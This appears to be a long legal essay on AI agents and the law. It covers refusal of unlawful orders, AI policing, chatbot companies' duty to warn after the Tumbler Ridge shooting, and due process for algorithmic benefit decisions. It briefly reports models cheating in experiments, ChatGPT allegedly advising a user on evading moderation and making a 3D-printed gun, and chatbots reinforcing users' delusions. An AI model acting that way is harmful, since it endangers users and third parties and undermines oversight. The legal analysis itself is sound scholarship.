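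Military law suggests a compromise. Soldiers may generally presume that an order is lawful, but must refuse one that any person of ordinary sense would know to be unlawful. An AI agent could similarly refuse obvious crimes and refer doubtful cases to an official or a judge. It would then not open matched files on its own authority in places where the law is unsettled, and the courts would still be the ones to settle it.

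Refusing even an obviously criminal order depends on reliable software. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) would require an AI agent to be verified before it is entrusted with government power. Verification matters because, in the cheating experiments, the warning that stated a general principle had little effect on three of the four models, which followed only the specific ban. Training may work better than a warning, but a tester would still have to try many kinds of illegal order, including ones that look like routine work.

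### Judging the user by an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin would instead hold the people behind AI systems responsible. Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended, and software, in their view, has no intentions, so a company could escape such a rule by replacing an employee with a program. Their 2024 article proposes judging the people and companies behind AI systems by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care. Courts could also ascribe an intention to the program based on what it did, as they often infer a person's intention from conduct.

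This proposal deals well with the person who turned the dial towards profit, who never asked for a lie and could truthfully deny knowing how the program would make money. Under an objective standard, liability would depend on whether a reasonable person would have seen the risk. The standard also removes a bad incentive that Kolt notices in agency law. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control the principal had, so a company might reduce its liability by giving its software more independence.

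Objective standards are better suited to awarding damages than to sending people to prison. Fraud, for example, requires an intention to deceive. A court that convicted a careless user because the program had behaved like a fraudster would be punishing the user for an intention nobody had. Prosecutors could still charge crimes of recklessness or negligence, but those usually carry lighter sentences.

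Liability also comes too late for some victims. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president who is losing an election and orders a team of military AI agents to kill the rival candidate. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. The president might therefore expect to escape punishment, although lawyers dispute whether the ruling goes that far. Human officers given the same order would have no such immunity and would have a duty to disobey it. The president could promise them pardons, but would have to trust all of them to keep quiet.

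For most businesses, however, the comparison favors liability. A large company has money to pay damages, a reputation to protect and records for a court to inspect. Its managers probably fear a lawsuit more than an assistant's conscience, and many human agents in the experiments cheated when asked. Liability should therefore be the main safeguard in commerce, and built-in refusal is most valuable where the principal's immunity, secrecy or poverty would make a lawsuit ineffective. O'Keefe and colleagues offer their proposal as an addition to liability.

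### Officers who hesitate

Losing the human power to refuse orders could do the most damage in police departments. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, argues that automated policing makes it easier to take and keep power because a ruler no longer has to win the loyalty of a large force. At the extreme, one person controlling the system could dominate an area without any human supporters. Tokson also worries about local government, since powerful sheriffs have a long history of corruption and automation would leave fewer people around them to notice or report it.

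Tokson's example is South Korea in 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and politicians barricaded the doors and pushed back the soldiers, who did not fire. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle, and he pointed it at her. She asked whether he was ashamed of himself, and he backed down, but an armed robot under the same orders would have felt no shame.

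The counterargument is that soldiers and police have often done as they were told. The South Korean soldiers did go to the parliament. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion told his men to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in occupied Poland, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted the offer before the killing began, though others dropped out later. American police enforced racial segregation for decades. Some officials in that period refused orders to desegregate schools, and a computer program that followed the law would have served Black children better.

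This history shows that refusal is unreliable, but it can restrain a government even when most officers comply. Suppose an illegal plan needs 300 officers, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will is about 95 percent. That figure is too high for a close-knit unit, because real officers influence one another. Even so, a commander cannot test their loyalty in advance without revealing the plan to somebody. Three hundred copies of the same program given the same order will probably all respond alike, so the commander can learn what to expect from the rest by testing one.

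Software that refuses illegal orders could restore part of this limit, but a government planning abuses would be unlikely to buy it by choice, so legislators would have to require it while most police were still human. Tokson wants courts to act early too. When deciding whether the police acted reasonably, they would consider whether a person controls a police robot and whether civilians oversee its use. Tokson also suggests letting local civilian boards approve or reject AI policing programmes, so that the decision would at least be made by people who do not take orders from the police chief.

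## The duty to warn and chatbots

A psychotherapist's duty to warn overrides a patient's confidentiality when keeping it would endanger someone else. Many people now tell chatbots what they might once have told a therapist, and OpenAI uses software to look for threats in what people write to ChatGPT. No American court appears to have decided yet whether a company that finds a threat has to tell anyone.

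### The duty in *Tarasoff*

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. Poddar did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar for observation. They detained him, decided that he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then told the staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

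Her parents sued, and these facts come from their complaint. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that they could bring a claim against the therapists. A therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone else must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

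The therapists had objected that patients will not speak openly if a therapist might repeat what they say. Justice Tobriner wrote for the majority that confidentiality has to yield when others are in danger, because "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." But the majority accepted that patients often make threats and seldom carry them out, so it said a therapist should reveal a threat only when this is necessary to avert danger, and should do so discreetly.

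Some courts then extended the duty much further. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010) describes a Nebraska case in which a patient shot strangers in a crowded nightclub, and a Delaware case in which a psychiatrist was liable for a fatal car crash five and a half months after a patient left hospital. Therapists lobbied for statutes to limit the duty, and 37 states passed them. Some of these laws require a warning, while others only permit one. Many apply only if the patient has threatened an identifiable person, and all protect a therapist who breaks a confidence in good faith.

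Therapists have seldom lost since then. Soulier and colleagues found 70 appeals between 1985 and 2006, of which therapists and hospitals won 47, plaintiffs won six and 17 went back to the trial courts. In states that require a warning, defendants most often won because the patient had never told the therapist of a threat against a particular person. More recently, *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counted 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that leave the choice to the therapist and four that have not recognised any duty.

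### What a chatbot company has instead

The duty depends on a special relationship. American law does not normally require anyone to control another person or to warn the people he might hurt. The California court made an exception because the therapists were treating Poddar. The campus police had held him in custody, but the court found that they had no such relationship with him or with Tarasoff, so they did not have to warn her. A chatbot company seems closer to the police than to the therapists. It can block a user, but it has not undertaken to treat anyone, and most of its customers want help with essays, recipes or code.

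Plaintiffs may be able to avoid this problem, because they need a special relationship only if the company merely failed to act. The *Tarasoff* majority also repeated the ordinary rule that people owe a duty of care to anyone their own conduct foreseeably endangers. If a chatbot encouraged or helped with a user's plans, the company's own product added to the danger, and plaintiffs can argue that it doesn't matter whether the company resembles a therapist.

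Professional judgment is harder to replace. In 1976 the American Psychiatric Association told the court that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The majority answered that a therapist needs only the skill that colleagues ordinarily have. Justice Mosk agreed with the result because these therapists had predicted the killing, but he would not have held anyone liable for failing to predict one. He questioned what standards a profession could have for predictions it could not reliably make.

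At a chatbot company, software makes the first judgment and employees make the next. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes reviewers trained in the company's policies, with mental health experts to help in difficult cases. These reviewers do not belong to a licensed profession with its own standards, so a court would have little to measure them against except company policies. A company that wrote a strict policy and sometimes broke it could look worse than one that had promised nothing. Mosk's narrower rule would at least be easy to apply, since a judge could ask what the reviewers had actually concluded.

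The victim may also be impossible to identify. Poddar had one woman in mind, but a chatbot user who describes shooting people at a school may not say which school, and may be writing a novel. Under a statute that requires an identifiable victim, even a therapist who heard the same description would probably have no duty to warn.

A therapist can take reasonable steps such as asking whether the patient owns a gun, arranging another appointment for the next day, seeking a hospital bed or telephoning the person at risk. A company usually closes the account. This stops the program from helping the user further, but it also stops the company from seeing what the user is planning. A therapist who responded to a threat only by cancelling the patient's remaining appointments would not have protected anybody. The company may also know the user only by an email address and have no way to reach the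 victim, in which case it can only contact the police.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI's software flagged her messages and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. The company closed her account but did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" the company then required before contacting police.

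On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed two members of her family at home, then shot six more people dead at the local secondary school and killed herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account after the ban, which its system for catching such users had missed.

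In the same letter, sent sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had relaxed its criteria some months earlier and would now report the account it had closed in June. She promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of returning users. The minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would also recheck cases it had previously flagged, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that the company did not specifically confirm this. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's policy, published that month, is to notify the police of an "imminent and credible risk" to others, even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. By June Canada's government had introduced a bill to make chatbot providers liable for harms, according to *OpenAI sued by mother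 of Montréal woman who died by suicide* (McLauchlan, 2026).

Survivors and bereaved families sued OpenAI and Altman in California, accusing the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the number of claims at 37. British Columbia's government filed its own suit in September. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reported the province's allegation that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, the case fits even Mosk's narrow rule, because the people whose job was to judge the danger had judged it serious. If the employees only disagreed, the plaintiffs will have to argue that OpenAI should have known the danger was serious.

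The province also claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Perhaps it could, but in *Tarasoff* the therapist did tell the police, who talked to Poddar and let him go. A call in June 2025 would have come almost eight months before the shooting, and the plaintiffs will have to show that the RCMP would probably have taken action with a lasting effect.

Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI first asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia, arguing that they concern the province's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. That list suggests whom OpenAI might later blame. The province replied that OpenAI decided in California not to call the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI also denies having the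 "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens a readily identifiable person. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that OpenAI had made this argument weeks earlier, in a motion whose full text became public on 7 December.

The motion also defends ChatGPT's conduct. By OpenAI's count, the program refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. After an update in autumn 2025, she complained about the new version and wrote that she would switch to another AI, and her use of ChatGPT fell by over 90 percent. Mother Jones, however, reported that ChatGPT had advised her on getting round OpenAI's moderation and on making a 3D-printed gun. The refusals help OpenAI answer the charge that its product assisted her, but they help less on the duty to warn because they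 suggest that its software had detected something wrong many times. If she did move to a competitor, that company would not have known her history.

So far the court has ruled only on sealing. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the conversations quoted in the complaints, except for instructions for making weapons and the names of living third parties. The RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has also denied having a duty to warn in a Florida lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

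### Warning a victim and warning a customer

In a California case filed in 2026, it is clear who was in danger. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, says her former boyfriend became convinced, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were after him. She says he used the program to write clinical-looking reports on her supposed psychological defects, which he sent to her family, friends and clients. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* quotes her complaint at length.

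According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged the man in August 2025 for activity involving mass-casualty weapons and shut his account. Doe alleges that an employee reviewed the ban the next day, decided it was a mistake and restored his access, although the account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was stalking. Doe reported him to OpenAI in November. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026 over bomb threats and an assault with a deadly weapon.

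A *Tarasoff* warning would have helped Doe little, because she already knew that her ex-boyfriend was dangerous. She says she needed OpenAI to cut off his access, so one of her claims is negligent entrustment, the theory that courts apply to someone who lends a car to a known drunk. Other people named in his conversations may not have known he was dangerous, and she is suing partly to make OpenAI warn them.

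Doe also claims, under product liability law, that OpenAI should have warned people that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions. That law requires manufacturers to warn people about product dangers they would not expect, as a drug maker does by listing side effects. Unlike a duty to warn a third party, which concerns what the company knew about one user, this duty concerns what it knew about its product in general.

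Two lawsuits over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams, also make this product claim. Soelberg killed Adams, 83, in their Connecticut home and then killed himself. Both estates say that months of conversation with ChatGPT fed his belief that people were plotting against him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court, where OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause his case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, partly because OpenAI might have known of a risk that users would harm themselves without knowing of a risk to others, or the reverse.

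A notice about delusions on ChatGPT's login page might satisfy the manufacturer's duty to warn. It might have made Soelberg more careful, though a notice may not persuade someone who believes his family is spying on him. It would not have warned Adams about her son. To protect her, someone at OpenAI would have had to notice Soelberg in particular and contact her or the police.

The product claims also face obstacles. Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have usually treated software as a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who posted Doe's complaint, doubts most of her claims because she alleges emotional distress without physical injury, and because the First Amendment has generally protected the makers of films, songs and video games from negligence suits over what their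 audiences did. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, and declined at that early stage to treat the program's output as protected speech. Volokh's free-speech objection is also weaker against a duty to warn, because a company that breached that duty would be liable for failing to warn of a threat, regardless of what its chatbot had told the user.

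### The case for a duty

Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, thinks courts should require AI companies to protect or warn people in some cases. The main reason, as in *Tarasoff*, is that somebody who has special knowledge of a danger and some responsibility for the person who poses it should not be free to ignore it. Lior adds that a chatbot company gives up less by reporting a user than a therapist does by reporting a patient, because it promises less confidentiality. A duty would also let judges ask the familiar question of whether the company behaved reasonably once alerted, without first deciding whether ChatGPT is a product or how it works.

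Lior's narrow proposal would begin with conversations that software has already flagged. Lior considers the Tumbler Ridge case fairly straightforward because people had also reviewed the messages. Another example is *Gavalas v. Google*, a suit filed in March 2026 by the father of a man who killed himself after what the complaint describes as a romance with Google's Gemini chatbot. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but no one restricted it. Since there was no outside victim to warn, Lior suggests that adult users might name an emergency contact. OpenAI announced a similar feature in April.

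This version of the duty answers the objection about clinical relationships better than a general comparison with therapists would. Therapists take on responsibility by treating someone. A company that monitors for violence, assigns staff to judge it and publishes criteria for calling the police has taken on a more limited responsibility, and a court could hold it to that. However, a company could escape the duty by stopping its monitoring. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness, but a judge would then have to decide how much monitoring to require, and a duty to monitor is much broader than the duty Lior starts with.

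### A million false alarms

Lior concedes that violence is very difficult to predict and that there would probably be many false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence, and its detector catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 990 of the 1,000, but also 999,999 people who are not planning violence, so only about one alert in a thousand would be correct.

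If the company reported every alert, police would receive a million false reports, so it has people check the alerts first. At ten minutes per alert, the checks would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for 83 full-time reviewers. A company with a billion users can afford that, but the reviewers have to be extremely accurate, as the table shows for two levels of skill.

| | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share of cases that are real |
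|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in a million |
| Flagged by the software | 990 | 999,999 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Reported, if reviewers catch 90% and wrongly pass on 1% | 891 | about 10,000 | about 8% |
| Reported, if reviewers catch 99% and wrongly pass on 0.1% | 980 | about 1,000 | about half |

Even if reviewers wrongly reported only one in every hundred harmless users they reviewed, eleven out of twelve reports to the police would still be mistaken. For half the reports to be right, reviewers would have to be as accurate as the software and not be fooled by the same things, which is unlikely if both read the same messages. A violent short story that the software flags as a plan may also look like one to a tired employee. A therapist can resolve such doubts by asking the patient. Reviewers could do better if they had other evidence, such as months of earlier conversations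 or a report like Doe's from somebody who knew the user.

The *Tarasoff* majority called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for lives saved. It was thinking of therapists, who each see a limited number of patients and know them well. Even if therapists' predictions were usually wrong, they might give a few mistaken warnings for every correct one, while chatbots might give a thousand. Careful review brings that ratio closer to what the court might have had in mind, so the argument for a duty to warn depends on that review.

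A mistaken report can also do more harm than a therapist's telephone call to a potential victim. Police who hear that somebody is planning a shooting will probably arrive armed, and the person who opens the door may be confused, suicidal or mentally ill. In *Case v. Montana*, the recent Supreme Court decision on emergency entry, officers entered a man's home because they feared he would kill himself, and one of them shot and wounded him. Someone could also send police to an enemy's house by typing threats into the enemy's account. Where there is time, a company could reduce these risks by asking a crisis team or a contact chosen by the user to check on the user. It could also tell the police that the report is based on a chatbot conversation and that nobody has confirmed it.

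For most users the greater harm would be to privacy. A company afraid of lawsuits would scan more conversations, keep them longer and report doubtful ones. The police would then receive, without asking, private messages that they would ordinarily need a warrant to demand. A law that ordered companies to scan, however, might make those companies government agents under the Fourth Amendment. Users who feared a report might also stop confiding in chatbots, including people whom a chatbot would have urged to get help. In 1976 the psychiatrist Alan Stone similarly warned that *Tarasoff* could be a disaster for psychotherapy, but by 1984 he accepted that the damage had been smaller than he had feared, as Soulier and colleagues recount. Therapy patients, however, had legal protection for nearly everything they said besides threats.

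### Confiding without privilege

That protection, called privilege, lets a person keep certain confidential conversations out of court, even when they would be useful evidence. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised it for psychotherapy in federal courts. Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer, had shot a man dead and then gone to a licensed social worker for counselling. The man's family sued and demanded the counsellor's notes. The Court refused to allow this, reasoning that people will not speak frankly in therapy if a judge might later decide that their words are needed at a trial. In a footnote, it added that the privilege would have to give way if disclosure by the therapist were the only way to avert a serious threat of harm.

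Chatbot users currently have no such privilege. *United States v. Heppner*, a February 2026 decision from the federal court in Manhattan, concerned legal advice, but much of its reasoning would apply to therapy. Bradley Heppner, a businessman facing fraud charges, had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out possible defences and then given the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that prosecutors could use the documents because Claude is not a lawyer, Heppner's lawyers had not told him to consult it, and Anthropic's privacy policy warned users that the company might disclose their data, including to the government. A chatbot is not a licensed therapist either, and a user who has accepted a similar policy would struggle to show that a conversation about depression was confidential.

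If courts or legislators now impose a duty to warn on chatbot companies, users will risk being reported, as therapy patients do, without the legal confidentiality that patients get. Suppose a man says in anger, without meaning it, that he could kill his wife. A therapist would probably keep this to herself, and if the couple later divorced, the wife's lawyer would generally have trouble getting the therapist's notes. If he types it to a chatbot, the company may report him, and even if it does not, the lawyer may be able to demand the conversation years later.

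In arguing from weak confidentiality, Lior overlooks what users lose. The *Tarasoff* majority relied on a California statute that gave patients a broad privilege with a limited exception for danger, whereas chatbot users would be subject to the exception without having the privilege.

Legislators could give them both. Altman said in 2025 that conversations with an AI should have protection like that for conversations with a doctor or a lawyer. A statute could cover people who use a chatbot for emotional support and allow disclosure when somebody's life is at risk. It would have to limit what the company itself may do with these conversations, since it makes little sense to keep them from a judge while engineers and advertisers can use them. It would also need an exception for cases like Tumbler Ridge. Without Van Rootselaar's messages, the families cannot prove what OpenAI knew. A company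 that failed to warn anyone should not be able to keep such evidence out of court by invoking the user's privacy.

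## Notice, reasons and a hearing when software decides

The families suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting need the company's records to prove what it knew. When a state agency cuts people's benefits with the help of software, they have a similar problem, because only the agency or its contractor knows how the program reached its result. But the agency, unlike OpenAI, owes them procedural due process, which means notice, reasons and a fair chance to be heard.

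### Before the money stops

In the late 1960s, New York City could stop a family's welfare payments on a week's notice. The family could send a written statement to a senior official but could not appear in person, and got a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), Justice Brennan wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority that the hearing had to come first, because a family on welfare might have nothing to live on while it waited.

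The Court also required the agency to give timely notice with detailed reasons. Recipients must be able to speak to the decision-maker, present evidence, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. The decision-maker must be impartial, must not have taken part in the original decision, and must give reasons based only on the law and the evidence at the hearing. In 1970, the Court had no reason to consider whether the decision-maker must be a person.

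A recipient who questions a caseworker may show that the caseworker misheard something or holds a grudge, but there is little to ask an official who only reads out a program's result.

Courts seldom require as much as *Goldberg* did. George Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when a state agency wrote to his doctors, concluded that he had recovered, told him why and invited him to reply in writing. It then stopped his payments without a hearing. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, held that this was lawful and named three factors that courts still weigh:

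1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

Powell thought Eldridge probably needed the money less urgently than a family on welfare, because disability benefits do not depend on poverty. He also reasoned that doctors' reports suit a written procedure better than disputes about who is telling the truth, and that hearings for everyone would be expensive. Brennan dissented, pointing out that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture and were all sleeping in one bed.

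Powell wrote that the risk of error should be judged by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", but he thought that bare statistics rarely show whether a procedure is fair. The two sides had offered reversal rates ranging from 3.3 percent of all decisions to 58.6 percent of those that claimants appealed at one stage.

### The same mistake in every case

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how one bad rule in a program can affect a great many people. The government compared the fortnightly earnings that people on benefits had reported with their annual tax records. Where the two did not match, it often divided the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses his job and correctly reports no income for the second half. Averaging assigns him A$1,000 for every fortnight, so he appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight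 while on benefits. The method works only for people with steady earnings, who are the least likely to need benefits. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) puts the sum involved at $2.4 billion.

Caseworkers also misread rules, but a colleague may apply the same rule correctly, and a supervisor may notice the difference. A program with a misread rule built in applies it to everyone, so there are no differing results that might raise doubts.

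This affects both halves of Powell's second factor. The risk of error rises because a fault is no longer confined to one caseworker's decisions. The value of each possible safeguard also changes. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly cuts off 10,000 people, and one in twenty appeals and wins. The appeals correct 500 cases and leave 9,500 people without their money, and the agency may treat the 500 as unrelated mistakes. Testing the rule on a few invented claimants beforehand could have protected all 10,000. According to *Due Process on Hold* (2026), the law professor Jerry Mashaw observed long before these programs existed that disability benefit appeals bring only a small fraction of an agency's errors to light, because appealing is a burden.

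### Home care in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly Medicaid budget for their care. After the state changed the formula for these budgets in 2011, some people lost as much as 30 percent. The letters they received did not explain the new figure, and the state at first called the formula a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of about 4,000 people in *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

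*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations come to abandon such systems, notes that the lawsuit made the formula public. The state's records were so poor that it had discarded about two-thirds of them before working out the formula from the rest. In 2016 the federal judge held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, and ordered the state to repair it and test it regularly. The case is important because the judge applied due process to the formula itself. A clearer letter would not have been enough, since people can't usefully argue with a number that has no sound basis.

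In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. In 2016 the Department of Human Services gave the job to a program that sorted people into tiers based on their answers to a questionnaire. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The program also contained errors. It did not count cerebral palsy correctly, and the version the contractor installed ignored problems caused by diabetes.

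Seven people sued in state court. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court ruled for them without deciding whether the program was accurate. State law requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and let the public comment before adopting it, and the department's notice had not mentioned the new method of setting hours. A trial judge struck the method down in May 2018. A federal court had separately found a due process violation, and the state replaced the program in 2019, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026).

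Under the rulemaking argument, the plaintiffs did not have to understand the program or prove that it was wrong about any of them. They only had to show that the state had made a general rule without telling anyone. The argument also covers harsh rules that the software applies correctly. If a state openly decides to give everyone fewer hours, a hearing will not help Dobbs, because the official will confirm that the program followed the rule. People who object to the rule need a chance to oppose it before the state adopts it.

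But winning on this ground does not stop a state from publishing the same formula properly and using it again. Arkansas tried to revive its method with an emergency rule soon after losing, and the judge blocked that too. Some choices in software are also hard to recognise as rules. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* describes mandatory programs that leave out a line of reasoning the law permits. Officials using them never consider it, and a court reviewing the file can't see that anything is missing.

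In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) argue that Americans accept the great power of unelected agencies because the agencies are supposed to be experts, so an agency that relies on a program it cannot explain weakens its claim to that power. Kevin De Liban, who represented the Arkansas plaintiffs, and his coauthor Quay-de la Vallee argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2025) that the most effective way to limit the harm is to ask first whether an algorithm is appropriate for the job.

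### MiDAS and the three factors

MiDAS, the Michigan system that accused some 40,000 unemployed people of fraud, used logic trees, which are branching questions that lead to fixed results. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the program found fraud when a claimant did not return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers. Many people never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they had stopped checking once their benefits ended.

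Suppose Dana received $4,000 in benefits, found work and stopped checking her online benefits account. MiDAS later finds a mismatch in her earnings, gets no answer to its questionnaire and records fraud.

Her private interest is large. With the 400 percent penalty, Michigan demands $20,000. It can take the money from her wages and tax refunds, as it did to Grant Bauserman, the named plaintiff in one of the lawsuits. The state has also officially found that she was dishonest. Her case is weaker than a *Goldberg* family's in one respect, because she has a job and the state is not cutting off her only income. That difference largely disappears for somebody still out of work.

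The risk of error was very high, with an audited error rate of 93 percent for fraud findings. An employee who checked 20 files at random could have expected to find 18 or 19 mistakes within a couple of days. Reading all 40,000 files before accusing anyone would have taken 20,000 hours at half an hour each, and cost about $1 million at $50 an hour. Even that might not have been enough. When the state reviewed fraud findings in which an employee had taken some part, about 44 percent of those were wrong too. A human check helps, but it seems to help less than one would hope when the checker starts from the program's answer.

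Michigan has an interest in recovering money from people who cheat and in not paying staff to read thousands of honest claims, but not in collecting money that nobody owes. The state eventually refunded about $21 million and, as *Beyond Explanation* records, paid another $20 million in the Bauserman case. Checking every file would have cost a small part of that.

All three factors therefore favour a check before the accusation, the second so strongly that the others hardly matter. The courts never weighed these factors for the whole group, however. In the federal case, the trial judge would not let the claimants sue as a class because their situations differed too much. The handful left by the end had received notices and were not losing current benefits, so they were poor representatives of the people who fared worst under MiDAS. The Sixth Circuit regarded the program's finding as an internal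 step, since the state took money only months or years later, after notices and a chance to appeal. It was also deciding whether individual officials had broken clearly established law, which is harder to prove than an unfair procedure.

Claimants did better under the state constitution. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people could sue the agency for damages over a violation of due process. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) notes that the court had never allowed such damages before. They are available only if state law offers no other adequate remedy, but according to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*, the government cannot avoid liability by claiming immunity. The justices assumed the claimants' account was true to decide whether they could sue.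 The case later settled, so no trial court ruled on whether MiDAS had denied them due process.

### Scores that nobody could check

Idaho had to reveal its formula, but a private company that owns a program may refuse to reveal how it works. Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a score that estimated how much they had improved their students' test results, and treated low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS, a software company that the MiDAS claimants also sued, calculated the scores and kept its method secret. The teachers' expert got limited access during the lawsuit but still could not reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers that it would not correct one person's score, because it would have to redo the calculation for the whole district and everyone else's score might change.

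In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith let the due process claim go to trial, reasoning that a teacher who cannot check a score cannot show that it is wrong. He thought that if a public body's reliance on a secret formula violates due process, a court can strike down the policy without making the company, SAS, disclose the formula. This is a good answer to the trade secret objection, since the district had chosen to buy a product it could not explain. The parties settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify and paid $237,000 towards the teachers' legal costs.

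Eric Loomis lost a similar argument in Wisconsin with more at stake. Prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for future crime, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, would not disclose how the program weighted his answers.

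In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that using a risk score at sentencing had not violated Loomis's right to due process. He could check the answers that went into the program, many of which came from him or from public records, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and required them to explain what else supports the sentence. It also required reports containing a score to warn that the formula is secret, that it describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest it rates minority offenders as higher risks than it should.

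Checking the answers is useful, but it does not reveal a faulty formula. If COMPAS gives far too much weight to a man's age at first arrest, his score will be wrong even if every answer is right. The warning also gives the judge no guidance on how far to discount the score. It is odd that the Houston teachers, who stood to lose their jobs, got stronger protection than Loomis, who stood to lose his freedom. The Wisconsin judges would answer that a person sentenced Loomis and could have ignored the score, whereas a low score could by itself end a teacher's job. The strength of that answer depends on how freely judges actually ignore a "high risk" label.

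### Seventy-one lawsuits

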